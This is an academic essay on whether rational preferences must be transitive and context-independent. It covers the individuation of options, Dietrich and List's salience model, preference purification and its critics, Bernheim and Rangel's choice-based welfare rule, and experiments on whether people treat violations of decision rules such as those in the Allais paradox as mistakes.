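James Dreier, another philosopher, tried in 1996 to use the person's own preferences to judge whether a ranking like Maurice's is rational. Maurice's new ranking implies that he prefers home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can imagine that choice but never face it, because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is on offer. If he would prefer the imagined stay at home, Dreier accepts his preferences as transitive. If he would not, or if he had never noticed that his choices were circular, Dreier considers them irrational.

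The test is too lenient. Filipović points out that Herb can pass it, since he may well say that Fiat-offered-beside-Renault appeals to him more than Volkswagen does. The test can also fail people who seem reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, invents Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. When asked to imagine Maurice's choice, she still prefers the mountains to home, so she fails the test. Dreier could repair the test by checking every such imaginary preference, but then people would have to make many more comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

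Mamou's own defence of the Humeans is that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Every decision problem comes with the unstated assumption that its description includes everything the person cares about. When a textbook lists only the payouts for bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, the assumption is that the gambler takes no pleasure in the colour itself. If she does, the description is wrong and can't be used to judge her.

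Maurice's preferences are circular, and he is irrational, if the list of three holidays includes everything he cares about, but he is rational if the list of four outcomes does. He can't claim that both lists are complete, and decision theory does not determine which one is. Transitivity still has content, because it rules out some preferences on either list. Mamou applies the same reasoning to a well-known framing experiment, in which people prefer a programme that will save 200 of 600 patients to a gamble, but prefer the gamble when the programme's description says that 400 will die. They are inconsistent only if the numbers of deaths and survivors are all they care about.

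Some versions of decision theory seem to avoid the problem, because they give the same advice however finely someone describes the options. In Richard Jeffrey's version, the desirability of an option is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. With Maurice this gives

Des(home) = Des(home without cowardice) × P(no cowardice | home) + Des(home with cowardice) × P(cowardice | home).

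Suppose Maurice rates home without cowardice at 10, Rome at 8, mountaineering at 5 and home with cowardice at 2, and the two kinds of home are equally likely. Home then averages 6, below Rome but above mountaineering. Maurice chooses home over Rome and mountaineering over home, so the average ranks both pairs in the wrong order. An average would suit someone who had to rate "home" before learning what he would be turning down, but Maurice always knows. Mamou concludes that it is still an open question how Maurice should describe his options.

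Mamou wants a separate theory to answer it by deciding which descriptions are acceptable before decision theory begins. We could then distinguish someone who describes her options badly from someone who describes them well but reasons badly. This rescues the formal theory from Broome's charge but not the Humean view as a whole, and Mamou admits that an argument against that view might still succeed at the earlier stage. If a person's own interests decide what the description includes, Herb's description is acceptable, because he can truthfully say that he cares a great deal which shares appear alongside Fiat. Almost everyone else's description will be acceptable too. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that Humeans who adopt Mamou's solution can no longer use money pumps to argue for their rules.

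### Leaving the description alone

In the 2024 paper, Filipović concludes that no rule for splitting options can work. A rule based on what the person cares about uses the same interests to separate the outcomes and then to rank them, so hardly any preferences count as irrational under it. A rule based on an outside standard needs a theory of what people may care about, which will depend on circumstances. What counts as cowardly, for example, differs between cultures. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, but only one would be rational.

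Filipović recommends against splitting an option according to its alternatives. Options should be things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with whatever the alternatives were. A stolen 100 dollars and a gift of 100 dollars are still different options, because their histories differ whatever else was on offer. But staying at home is the same option whether Maurice turned down Rome or a mountain trip. Maurice's preferences are then circular, and since they are reasonable, rationality cannot always require transitivity.

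Maurice still needs a way to decide. Filipović borrows one from research on simple rules of thumb, especially the work of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a rule by how well it performs in a particular environment. If all three holidays are acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one that comes up and stop looking.

This proposal keeps the rules meaningful, because Herb can no longer escape them by relabelling his shares. It also matches how people talk, since most of us would say that Maurice stayed at home, not that he chose home-with-cowardice. But Filipović presents it as a brief draft, and it leaves open where transitivity does apply. Taking the first acceptable option is fine when planning a weekend away, but it would be odd if someone investing his savings chose among three companies according to the order in which a broker read them out. To explain why Maurice may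 have circular preferences and Herb may not, Filipović would have to judge that cowardice is worth caring about and that the name of the rejected share is not, which is the same judgement Broome needed to decide when to split an option.

### The last apple

People disagree much less about manners. In Amartya Sen's example, a polite dinner guest, called Erna in the first section, will not take the last apple in the basket. If we describe her options more finely, she would rather take an apple that leaves something for others than take nothing, but would rather take nothing than the last apple. She has kept the menu rule, because the last apple was not on the first menu.

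Mamou gives a version in which a guest's preferences form a full circle. The guest picks one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and the orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. This circle has the same structure as Maurice's, and it disappears in the same way once we count "the big apple, leaving the host the small one" as a separate outcome and rank it last.

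In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz takes cases like these to show that options must include more than the goods themselves, because politeness is not a property of a biscuit. Economists often treat options as bundles of goods. Schwarz objects elsewhere that this approach allows a person to prefer an apple to a banana but does not allow them to care about what is left for someone else. A theory that rules out such concern will misdescribe what many people value.

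### Dietrich and List's model

Dietrich and List account for manners without treating the same apple as two different options. They point out that the same slice of cake can be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, so a polite guest may take it only from the second. Calling it two slices would hide the fact that it is one. Building everything a person cares about into the options from the start is also difficult in practice, because an observer does not yet know what she cares about and can at best infer it from her choices.

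Their model therefore keeps the options simple and adds a description of how the person sees them. It starts with properties, which are features of an option x in a context K. Some belong to the option alone, such as being a low-fat yoghurt. Some belong to the context alone, such as background music in the shop. Others depend on both, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf. The model then has three parts:

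- P(x, K) is the set of properties that option x has in context K, out of a list that the researcher draws up beforehand.
- M(K) is the set of properties that the person cares about in context K. Dietrich and List call these motivationally salient.
- ≥ is a ranking of bundles of properties. It stays the same in every context.

In context K, the person sees option x as the set of properties that it has, P(x, K), and that are also salient, M(K), so x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K). She chooses x if x_K ≥ y_K for every other option y on offer. M may differ between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some listed property, which prevents a researcher from inventing changes of mood to fit the data.

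Pauline and William, two of the paper's dinner guests, are each offered a basket holding two small apples and one big banana. Both like large fruit, but they care more about not taking the last of any kind. They see each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, and they rank {small, polite} above {big}, so each takes an apple. Then the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The smell makes William forget his manners, so "polite" is no longer in M. He now sees each apple as {small} and the banana as {big}, so he takes the banana, while Pauline still takes an apple.

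Both guests' choices depend on the context, but in different ways. Dietrich and List call it context-variance when the context changes which properties a person cares about, as the smell of chocolate does for William. They call it context-relatedness when some of the properties a person cares about involve the context. Pauline cares about the same things at every dinner, but whether taking a banana is polite depends on how many there are. Similarly, a professor might vote for a reform when the dean has followed the proper procedure and against the same reform when the dean has not.

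Dietrich and List associate context-variance with framing effects and other limits on rationality, and context-relatedness with more sophisticated behaviour such as following norms. They don't claim that this always holds, and there are clear exceptions. For example, a visit to the doctor may make someone care about fat content for the rest of the day, and she may be glad that it did.

### Two explanations of Ruth's edits

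Suppose Ruth has edited all her reports at the office on weekdays and all her letters at home on Sundays. A blunt edit is thorough (it removes every weak sentence), and a gentle edit is faithful (it keeps her wording). The model can explain her choices in two ways.

In the first explanation, the place changes what she cares about. At the office only "thorough" is salient, so she sees a blunt edit as {thorough} and a gentle one as the empty bundle, and prefers the blunt edit. At home only "faithful" is salient, and she prefers the gentle edit. In the second explanation, she cares about the same three properties everywhere: whether an edit is thorough, whether it is faithful, and whether the reader is family. The last is a property of the context. It belongs to both edits of a letter and to neither edit of a report, but it changes how thoroughness and faithfulness compare.

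| | Blunt edit | Gentle edit | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place changes what is salient: report at the office | {thorough} | { } | blunt |
| Place changes what is salient: letter at home | { } | {faithful} | gentle |
| Reader always counts: report at the office | {thorough} | {faithful} | blunt |
| Reader always counts: letter at home | {thorough, family} | {faithful, family} | gentle |

Her record doesn't favour either explanation, but they predict different choices next Tuesday, when she will be at her desk writing to her aunt between two reports. If being at the office changes what she cares about, she will accept blunt edits to the letter, but if her preference depends on who will read it, she will want gentle ones.

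The difference also affects how to judge her. If she accepts the blunt edits to her letter on Tuesday but regrets them on Sunday, she resembles William after the pear arrived. If she wants gentle edits to family letters wherever she writes them, she resembles Pauline, and her preferences don't need correcting.

### What choices can and cannot test

The model rules out some patterns of choice, provided that the list of properties is short. Dietrich and List prove that a pattern of choices fits the model exactly when two conditions hold. Within a context, a person must treat options with the same listed properties alike. And if she has ever chosen one of the bundles now on offer when all the others were also available, she must choose it now. Suppose the list contains only the three properties in Ruth's second explanation and whether she is at home. One Sunday, she accepts a blunt edit of a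 letter to her aunt and rejects a blunt edit of a letter to her brother. She has made opposite choices from the same bundles, so no ranking and no pattern of salience can fit both.

A researcher could add "the reader is her brother" to the list, and the choices would fit again. With enough such additions, the list could be made to fit any choices. The extreme case is a list with a separate property for every option in every context, which brings back the emptiness problem in full. Dietrich and List reply that the older theory has the same weakness, because its tests depend on how finely the options are described. They add that their own model at least makes the assumption explicit. They advise leaving out properties that could not plausibly matter to anyone, such as whether the label on a yoghurt has an even number of letters.

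Choices alone may not reveal which of the remaining properties matter. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, in a place that serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. The colour of the cup predicts her choices as well as the taste does, but it is not a reason for them. Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List never give an informative account of what makes a property salient. They could define a salient property as one that is the person's reason for her preference, but then they could not use salience to explain what reasons are.

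Dietrich and List do suggest ways to choose between explanations that fit equally well. A researcher can prefer the explanation with fewer salient properties, or the one in which salience changes less from context to context. These aims conflict in Ruth's case, because the first explanation of her edits needs only one salient property at a time, while the second needs three but keeps them constant. A researcher can also ask Ruth, though they suggest that people may know what they care about in a situation better than they know what made them care about it. Ruth could probably say that she wanted the letter to sound like her, but she might not notice that she stops wanting this at her desk.

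None of this shows whether a property should count. Dietrich and List exclude properties that are psychologically implausible, while Broome wants to exclude those that give no good reason for a preference, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose Ruth comments gently on the reports of trainees who laugh at her jokes and bluntly on everyone else's. Whether the author laughs at her jokes could easily influence a manager, so that property can go on the list, and her choices will then satisfy both of Dietrich and List's conditions. A trainee with a heavily marked report could accept this and still object that his sense of humour has nothing to do with how she should edit his work.

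## Whether a true preference lies behind the varying choices

Ruth's trainee thinks that some influences on her choices should not count, and economists often think the same about consumers. Economists usually measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, but preferences can respond to things that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone would go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Hearing that the mug is already yours is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether the sellers valued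 the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

### Removing the mistakes

Many economists respond with preference purification. They treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, and count her as better off when she gets that. The best-known advocates are Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) recommends steering people by changing how options are presented. By their standard, a decision is bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They say they want to make people better off as judged by those people themselves. On their view, a cafeteria director who moves the fruit to the front of the counter could be helping her customers get what they really want.

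Purification is sometimes straightforward. Energy suppliers may sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Anyone who buys a fixed amount of energy would rather pay less for it, so the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the customer thinks of them. Infante and colleagues therefore accept that failing to pick the cheapest is a mistake.

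There is no comparable standard for ranking an apple against a chocolate bar. In a 1998 field experiment, workers picked a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day when they chose is a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, but the experiment can't show which snack they would have picked if it hadn't influenced them.

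Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker published a more technical method in 2001 for professionals who must decide for someone else. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks, and the answers conflict with expected utility theory. In this standard theory of choice under risk, a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. The doctor fits a different model to the answers, one that lets the patient overweight or underweight probabilities and give extra weight to losses. She then removes both features from the model and chooses a treatment using the patient's values for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

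Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error was. They apply the method to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Many people prefer 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 500,000. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second choice only removes an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 dollars from both options in the first.

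The doctor's model can explain the pattern. If w(p) is the weight that a person gives to a probability p, the pattern can arise when w(1.00) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10), which means that a drop from 100 to 99 per cent matters more to her than a drop from 11 to 10 per cent. The correction replaces w(p) with p, as if she had misjudged the odds. But someone who has just heard that a chance is 1 per cent would presumably say so if asked, so she has no false belief to correct. The method therefore makes her choices fit the theory without finding a mistake in her reasoning.

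### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues make a general case against purification, which depends on these steps:

1. A purified preference is what a person would choose with no failure of attention, information, intelligence or self-control.
2. It can guide a planner only if it does not itself vary with the context. If the customers' purified preference between cake and fruit depended on the display, the cafeteria director could not use it to arrange the display.
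3. Purifiers present it as the person's own judgement, so its coherence cannot come from an outside ranking such as price.
4. Purification therefore assumes that everyone has a capacity for reasoning that would produce complete and context-free preferences if nothing interfered with it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent.
5. Psychology gives no support for such a capacity. To explain why a display changes people's choices, it is enough to explain how attention changes the weight they give to each feature of the food. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing.
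6. Even perfect reasoning may fail to rank two options.

A thought experiment supports the last step. Joe picks cake or fruit according to which is more prominent on the counter. He isn't indifferent, because he would pay a little extra for the one he picks. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but he also has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, and he knows every published fact. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, yet he too is drawn to whichever is more prominent.

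Suppose SuperReasoner's reasoning does not settle whether the enjoyment or the health is worth more, and he follows his inclination. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he breaks. His choices may therefore depend on the display even though he makes none of the errors that purifiers want to remove. A purifier could insist that a rational person must have a preference between any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and the director would learn nothing from it about what Joe had wanted all along.

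Purifiers need a right answer for every pair of options they want to rank, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a method for producing one exists. This objection still applies if someone thinks there is a right answer about cake and fruit, and so rejects the supposition that reasoning leaves that choice open. It is weaker where an outside fact settles the ranking, as with the energy tariffs.

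### Joe at the mirror

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who supports purification as a way of measuring welfare, replied that purification does not need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and concludes that Joe prefers fruit and makes a mistake when he takes the cake.

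Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding details to Joe's story. Joe also cares about small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he is hungry and sees the cake in the cafeteria, he decides that this is an occasion for spontaneity. At home, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted, while still in the cafeteria, having to eat the cheaper fruit. Hausman has to assume that Joe's judgment at the mirror reflects his true self. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when he gives it.

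This reply works only if Joe really does regret resisting the cake as well as eating it. Suppose instead that he wishes he could resist the cake even while he is hungry and looking at it, and is glad afterwards whenever he has resisted. His judgement is then the same in both situations, and only his behaviour differs. Hausman's reading is much more convincing in that case. An adviser can find out whether this is true of Joe by asking him before lunch as well as after.

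### Coherence without an inner agent

Lukas Beck, another philosopher, argued in 2023 that purified preferences need not come from any process inside the person. On his account, they are the preferences she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to those she has now. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose fruit to do so, and yet intends to choose cake. Changing the last intention makes him coherent, so his purified preference is for fruit.

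Joe would also become coherent if he dropped his intention to stay healthy, and that is a single change too. Beck would break such ties with general evidence about what is good for people, which favours health. That is sensible, but it means Joe's own attitudes no longer decide the matter. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts that there may be good reasons to lean towards health, but points out that an economist who does so is no longer simply deferring to the person.

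The fallacy in Thoma's title is the inference that, since people ought to have precise preferences, economists can measure their welfare precisely. Someone might be choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside. She prefers the first after an annoying commute, but the second when she is in an estate agent's office full of pictures of nature. If she has never settled how much commuting a bigger flat is worth, neither choice goes against her interests. Rationality may require her to settle this, but it does not follow that it requires a particular answer. If changing her mind did her no harm, an economist who declares one flat to be her true preference and steers her back to it has interfered without benefiting her.

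The most detailed recent defence of the idea that informed preferences determine welfare, Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), gives up some of this precision. It distinguishes three kinds of preference. Actual preferences are those people have. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences are those they can form from accurate information and considered judgement, even if these preferences remain partly inconsistent. Fumagalli holds that satisfying people's informed preferences makes them better off.

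Like Beck, Fumagalli thinks that purification does not require an inner agent, because the tests concern what a preference is like and not how the mind produced it. Besides observing choices, economists can ask factual questions to check whether people understood the options, or track their eyes to see whether they looked at all of them. Fumagalli concedes that such evidence may only narrow the range of plausible answers. The defence therefore answers the objection about the inner agent, but it does not show that every conflict between choices has a solution.

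Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but does not think economists should therefore stop using them. Economists should instead find out what in the person's decision-making led to each context-dependent choice, because that determines whether they may correct it. If Joe wants cake at birthday parties and fruit on working days, his true preference may vary with the occasion, and there is nothing to correct. Economists may correct his choice if he took the cake because he did not see the fruit. His choice in the cafeteria is harder to classify because he saw both, and the display changed how much he cared about each. Knowing this does not settle whether the change was a distortion.

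### Preferences made in the asking

Purification also assumes that a preference existed before anyone asked about it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* collects evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. The classic evidence is a reversal between choosing and pricing. Suppose one bet pays 10 dollars nine times out of ten and another pays 90 dollars one time out of ten, so that each pays 9 dollars on average. A person typically picks the likely win when choosing between the bets, but puts a higher price on the long shot when valuing them separately. She might price the likely win at 8 dollars and the long shot at 12.

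Her choice implies that she prefers the first bet, but her prices imply that she prefers the second. A common explanation is that pricing a bet draws her attention to the size of the prize, whereas choosing between bets draws it to the chance of winning. Hausman suggested finding people's true preferences through experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues cite this reversal in reply, because neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method. Slovic's earlier article *The construction of preference* raises the more basic question of how preferences can be said to exist at all if different ways of asking produce different rankings.

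They can exist in some cases and not in others. Nobody has to construct a preference for 10 dollars over 5, and Ruth has wanted gentle edits to her letters for years. Construction is more plausible when the options are unfamiliar or when they trade one good thing against a very different one, as the two bets do with the chance of winning and the size of the prize. Even then, people may build their answers partly out of values they have had for a long time. (A later section considers what constructed answers do to the data used to train AI systems.)

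### Ranking only what no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid the question of what lies behind people's choices. They rank option x above option y (written x P\* y) only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the other options or how they are presented. When the person's choices conflict, they leave the options unranked.

Suppose Ruth can buy full insurance cover for her phone for 90 dollars, half cover for 45, or no cover. One version of the web page has full cover already ticked. The other shows how much she would save with less cover. On the first page, she ranks full cover first, half cover second and no cover last. On the second, she ranks half cover first, no cover second and full cover last.

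| Options compared | Her choice with the box ticked | Her choice with the savings message | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cover and no cover | half | half | half above no cover |
| Full cover and half cover | full | half | unranked |
| Full cover and no cover | full | no cover | unranked |

Two of the three pairs stay unranked. The one ranking is still useful because it rules out no cover whenever half cover is available. But if the shop offered only full cover or nothing, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank the two options.

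A stronger savings message could leave none of the pairs ranked, if it completely reversed her first ranking so that she preferred no cover to half and half to full. Half cover would remain acceptable even though she would never pick it from all three, because she prefers it to no cover on one page and to full cover on the other. Bernheim and Rangel defend this kind of result with the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. His choices alone could mean that leaving with nothing is best for him, since he chose that, or that strawberry is, since he chose it whenever the decision was simple.

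The rule has two attractive properties. It never ranks one option on a menu above another that the person would choose from that menu, and no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. It also never produces a circle. If it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, the person could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would rank below another on the menu. The professor's preferences among her three contracts form a circle, but if she would take A when all three are available, the rule ranks A above B and B above C. It leaves A and C unranked, because she takes C when only those two are available but A when all three are.

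Applying the rule requires deciding which features belong to the frame and which to the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, but the time of the decision would change, so it belongs to the frame. By this test too, the ticked box is part of the frame. Ruth's aunt is part of the option because she will read the letter whoever approves the edits, so Ruth's choices of blunt reports and gentle letters do not conflict.

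An analyst may also discard some choices before applying the rule, which can greatly change the result. Discarding a frame can only add rankings, whereas adding one can only remove them. Suppose the savings message quoted the saving over two years and Ruth thought it was for one year. If the analyst discards her choices on that page, her choices with the ticked box are enough to rank all three options, with full cover at the top. Fumagalli reports a strict definition of mistakes from Bernheim's later work, under which the person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and must otherwise have chosen something else. Ruth's misreading meets this definition if it changed her choice, but the effect of a ticked box that merely made full cover seem normal does not. Without such a limit, an analyst could discard every choice that looked unwise,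 and the rule would become another form of purification.

With sums of money, the rule can give a useful range even when it gives no single value. If one person valued the mug at 7.12 dollars as a seller and 3.12 as a chooser, an adviser could say that she should accept 8 dollars for it and refuse 2, but could not advise her on amounts between the two values. Fumagalli defends such ranges as informative, but Bernheim admits that the method may not settle much where inconsistencies are widespread.

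### What to tell Ruth

Suppose Ruth's phone cover is due for renewal, and her assistant knows how she chose on both pages. If it purified her preferences with the doctor's method, it would remove any extra weight she gives to losses and small probabilities. It would then probably recommend no cover, because the cover costs more than twice the average loss and she can afford to replace the phone. But she may buy cover to avoid worrying about the phone. In that case, the assistant would have overruled her while claiming to act on her true preference.

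Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices vary with the context might still want others to respect those choices. On that view, the assistant should let Ruth choose and carry out her decision. If it has to decide for her, as the doctor does for the unconscious patient, it can use a model in which her preferences are consistent, as long as it treats that consistency as a simplification. Infante and colleagues compare such a model to an economic model that assumes every job seeker has one home, although some people have two and others have none.

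On Fumagalli's view, the assistant should do more before leaving the decision to her. It should check that she knows the price, the odds and what the policy covers, and follow her preference if she reaches a steady one. On Abrahamson's view, it should also find out why the two pages affected her differently, and correct her only if the reason is a mistake. If she is constructing her preference as she answers, the assistant can't find a neutral way to ask, so it can only ask in more than one way and see whether her answers agree.

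Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the assistant should advise against having no cover, show her the other two options and leave the choice to her. It can also tell her to stop buying and cancelling cover on the website that keeps 10 dollars each time, because she would rather have the money whichever page she sees. It can give this advice even if it doesn't know which cover she should settle on.

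## Whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes

Ruth's assistant could also show her that she takes full phone insurance on one web page and none on the other, and ask whether she wants to change either choice. If she does, she has judged one of her own choices to be a mistake, and the assistant hasn't needed a theory of what she truly prefers.

In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed defining behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. This standard is called subjective rationality because the same two choices may be a mistake for one person and reasonable for another. Gilboa also wanted to use it to judge the rules of decision theory. If people who break a rule want to follow it once they understand it, the rule is good advice, however often they break it.

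### Savage's second thoughts

The best-known person to judge his own choices in this way was Leonard Savage, who worked out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) describe the episode in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. During a lunch break at a conference in Paris in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave Savage the two hypothetical choices from the last section, now known as the Allais paradox. Like many people, Savage took the certain prize in the first choice and the smaller chance of a larger prize in the second, which contradicted his own theory.

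He later looked at the gambles another way. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets to decide how many dollars each gamble pays. The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | nothing |
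| Gamble 4 | nothing | 2.5 million | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles, so Savage thought they should not affect his decision. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets. If u(x) is the value he gives to a prize of x, and winning nothing has the value 0, taking Gamble 1 implies that 0.11 × u(500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u(2.5 million), and taking Gamble 4 implies the reverse. Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

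Savage could equally have made his choices consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues argue more generally that when a person's choices break a rule, this does not show which choice is wrong. They find nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning, but they deny that it entitles economists to correct other people's choices.

Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, and many people have agreed with him. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave a version of the problem to 29 people, showed them arguments against their choices, and asked them again. Few changed their minds. The sample was small, though, and no real money was at stake.

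Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 of them broke Savage's rule, but 32 of those followed it after reading an argument for doing so. The other 87 followed the rule at first, but 33 of them broke it after reading an argument for Allais's side. The number of people breaking the rule hardly changed, from 60 to 61, but 50 of those 61 now made Allais's pair of choices. Only 11 made the opposite pair (the equivalent of Gambles 2 and 3), for which they had been given no argument. People seem more willing to give up an inconsistency when they can't find a reason for it.

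### Choosing the rules first

None of these people had said beforehand whether they accepted the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked about the rules first. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. Endorsing rules. Each participant saw 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries paying up to 30 dollars. For each rule, she decided whether it should make a choice for her or whether she would rather choose for herself. Six were standard rules of decision theory. Six were control rules that reversed the standard ones, so that someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. The other six were meaningless fillers.
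2. Choosing lotteries. She made 33 choices between lotteries, including many that had led people to break the rules in earlier experiments.
3. Reconciling conflicts. Whenever her choices broke a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

One decision, picked at random, determined her pay, so endorsing a rule she did not want could cost her money.

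About 85 per cent of participants endorsed each standard rule, but only about 10 per cent endorsed each control rule, so they were not just agreeing to everything. Endorsing a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had endorsed 30 per cent of the time and rules they had not endorsed 24 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

The table shows how many participants endorsed each standard rule and how they dealt with the conflicts. (A few did something else, such as changing their choices and still breaking the rule.)

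| Rule | What it requires | Endorsed | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Menu rule | The lottery chosen from three is still chosen from two | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | The same pair always gets the same choice | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
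| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Across all six rules, participants changed their choices in 47 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13 per cent. With the control rules, they changed their choices in only 20 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard rules are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalising from lotteries they had picked to produce violations.

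Participants left more than a third of their conflicts with standard rules unresolved. Some may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged a dollar for choosing without the rule, participants endorsed more rules and so had more conflicts to deal with. They left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved, but 65 per cent of their last. Tiredness does not explain why dominance was the most popular rule and also the one they least often changed their choices to satisfy. Participants who had decided against dominance could have dropped it, but only 21 per cent of the conflicts with it ended that way. Many participants probably did not see how their choices broke the rule.

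An online follow-up with 500 people tested only independence, which is closely related to the rule Savage broke. Three-quarters endorsed it and a quarter endorsed its reverse. But when people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices 31 per cent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its reverse. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If changing one's choices were a sign of having understood the rule, we would expect the high scorers to favour changing their choices more than the low scorers did.

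### Results for each rule

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and corrected for some participants having many more conflicts than others. For each rule, they tested whether participants changed their choices to satisfy it more often than to satisfy its reverse. The difference was reliable for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the menu rule.

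People may still accept the other four. Participants usually changed their choices to satisfy consistency, but too few had endorsed its reverse for a useful comparison. The evidence is weaker for dominance and independence, where participants left about half of the conflicts unchanged.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment online with 451 Americans, testing only the menu rule. The rule was endorsed by 78 per cent and its reverse by 51 per cent, so at least 29 per cent endorsed both, although they give opposite instructions. Participants who had broken the menu rule removed 21 per cent of their violations by changing their choices, against 7 per cent for the reverse rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. The effect appeared again but was much smaller. Even though the menu rule is one of the two with the best evidence, participants did not change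 their choices in response to most violations.

### Mistakes and intentions

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the original design had made the rules look too attractive. In their main experiment, 237 participants in Bonn judged four rules: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. There were no control rules, and the instructions used the term "choice assistant" instead of "decision rule". In the last stage, participants reviewed all their choices for each rule, including those that obeyed it and those that broke a rule they had never endorsed.

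The experimenters also lined up the outcomes of the two lotteries, so that participants could see what they would miss by choosing one over the other. In this example, a random draw selects one column, and the amounts are in euros:

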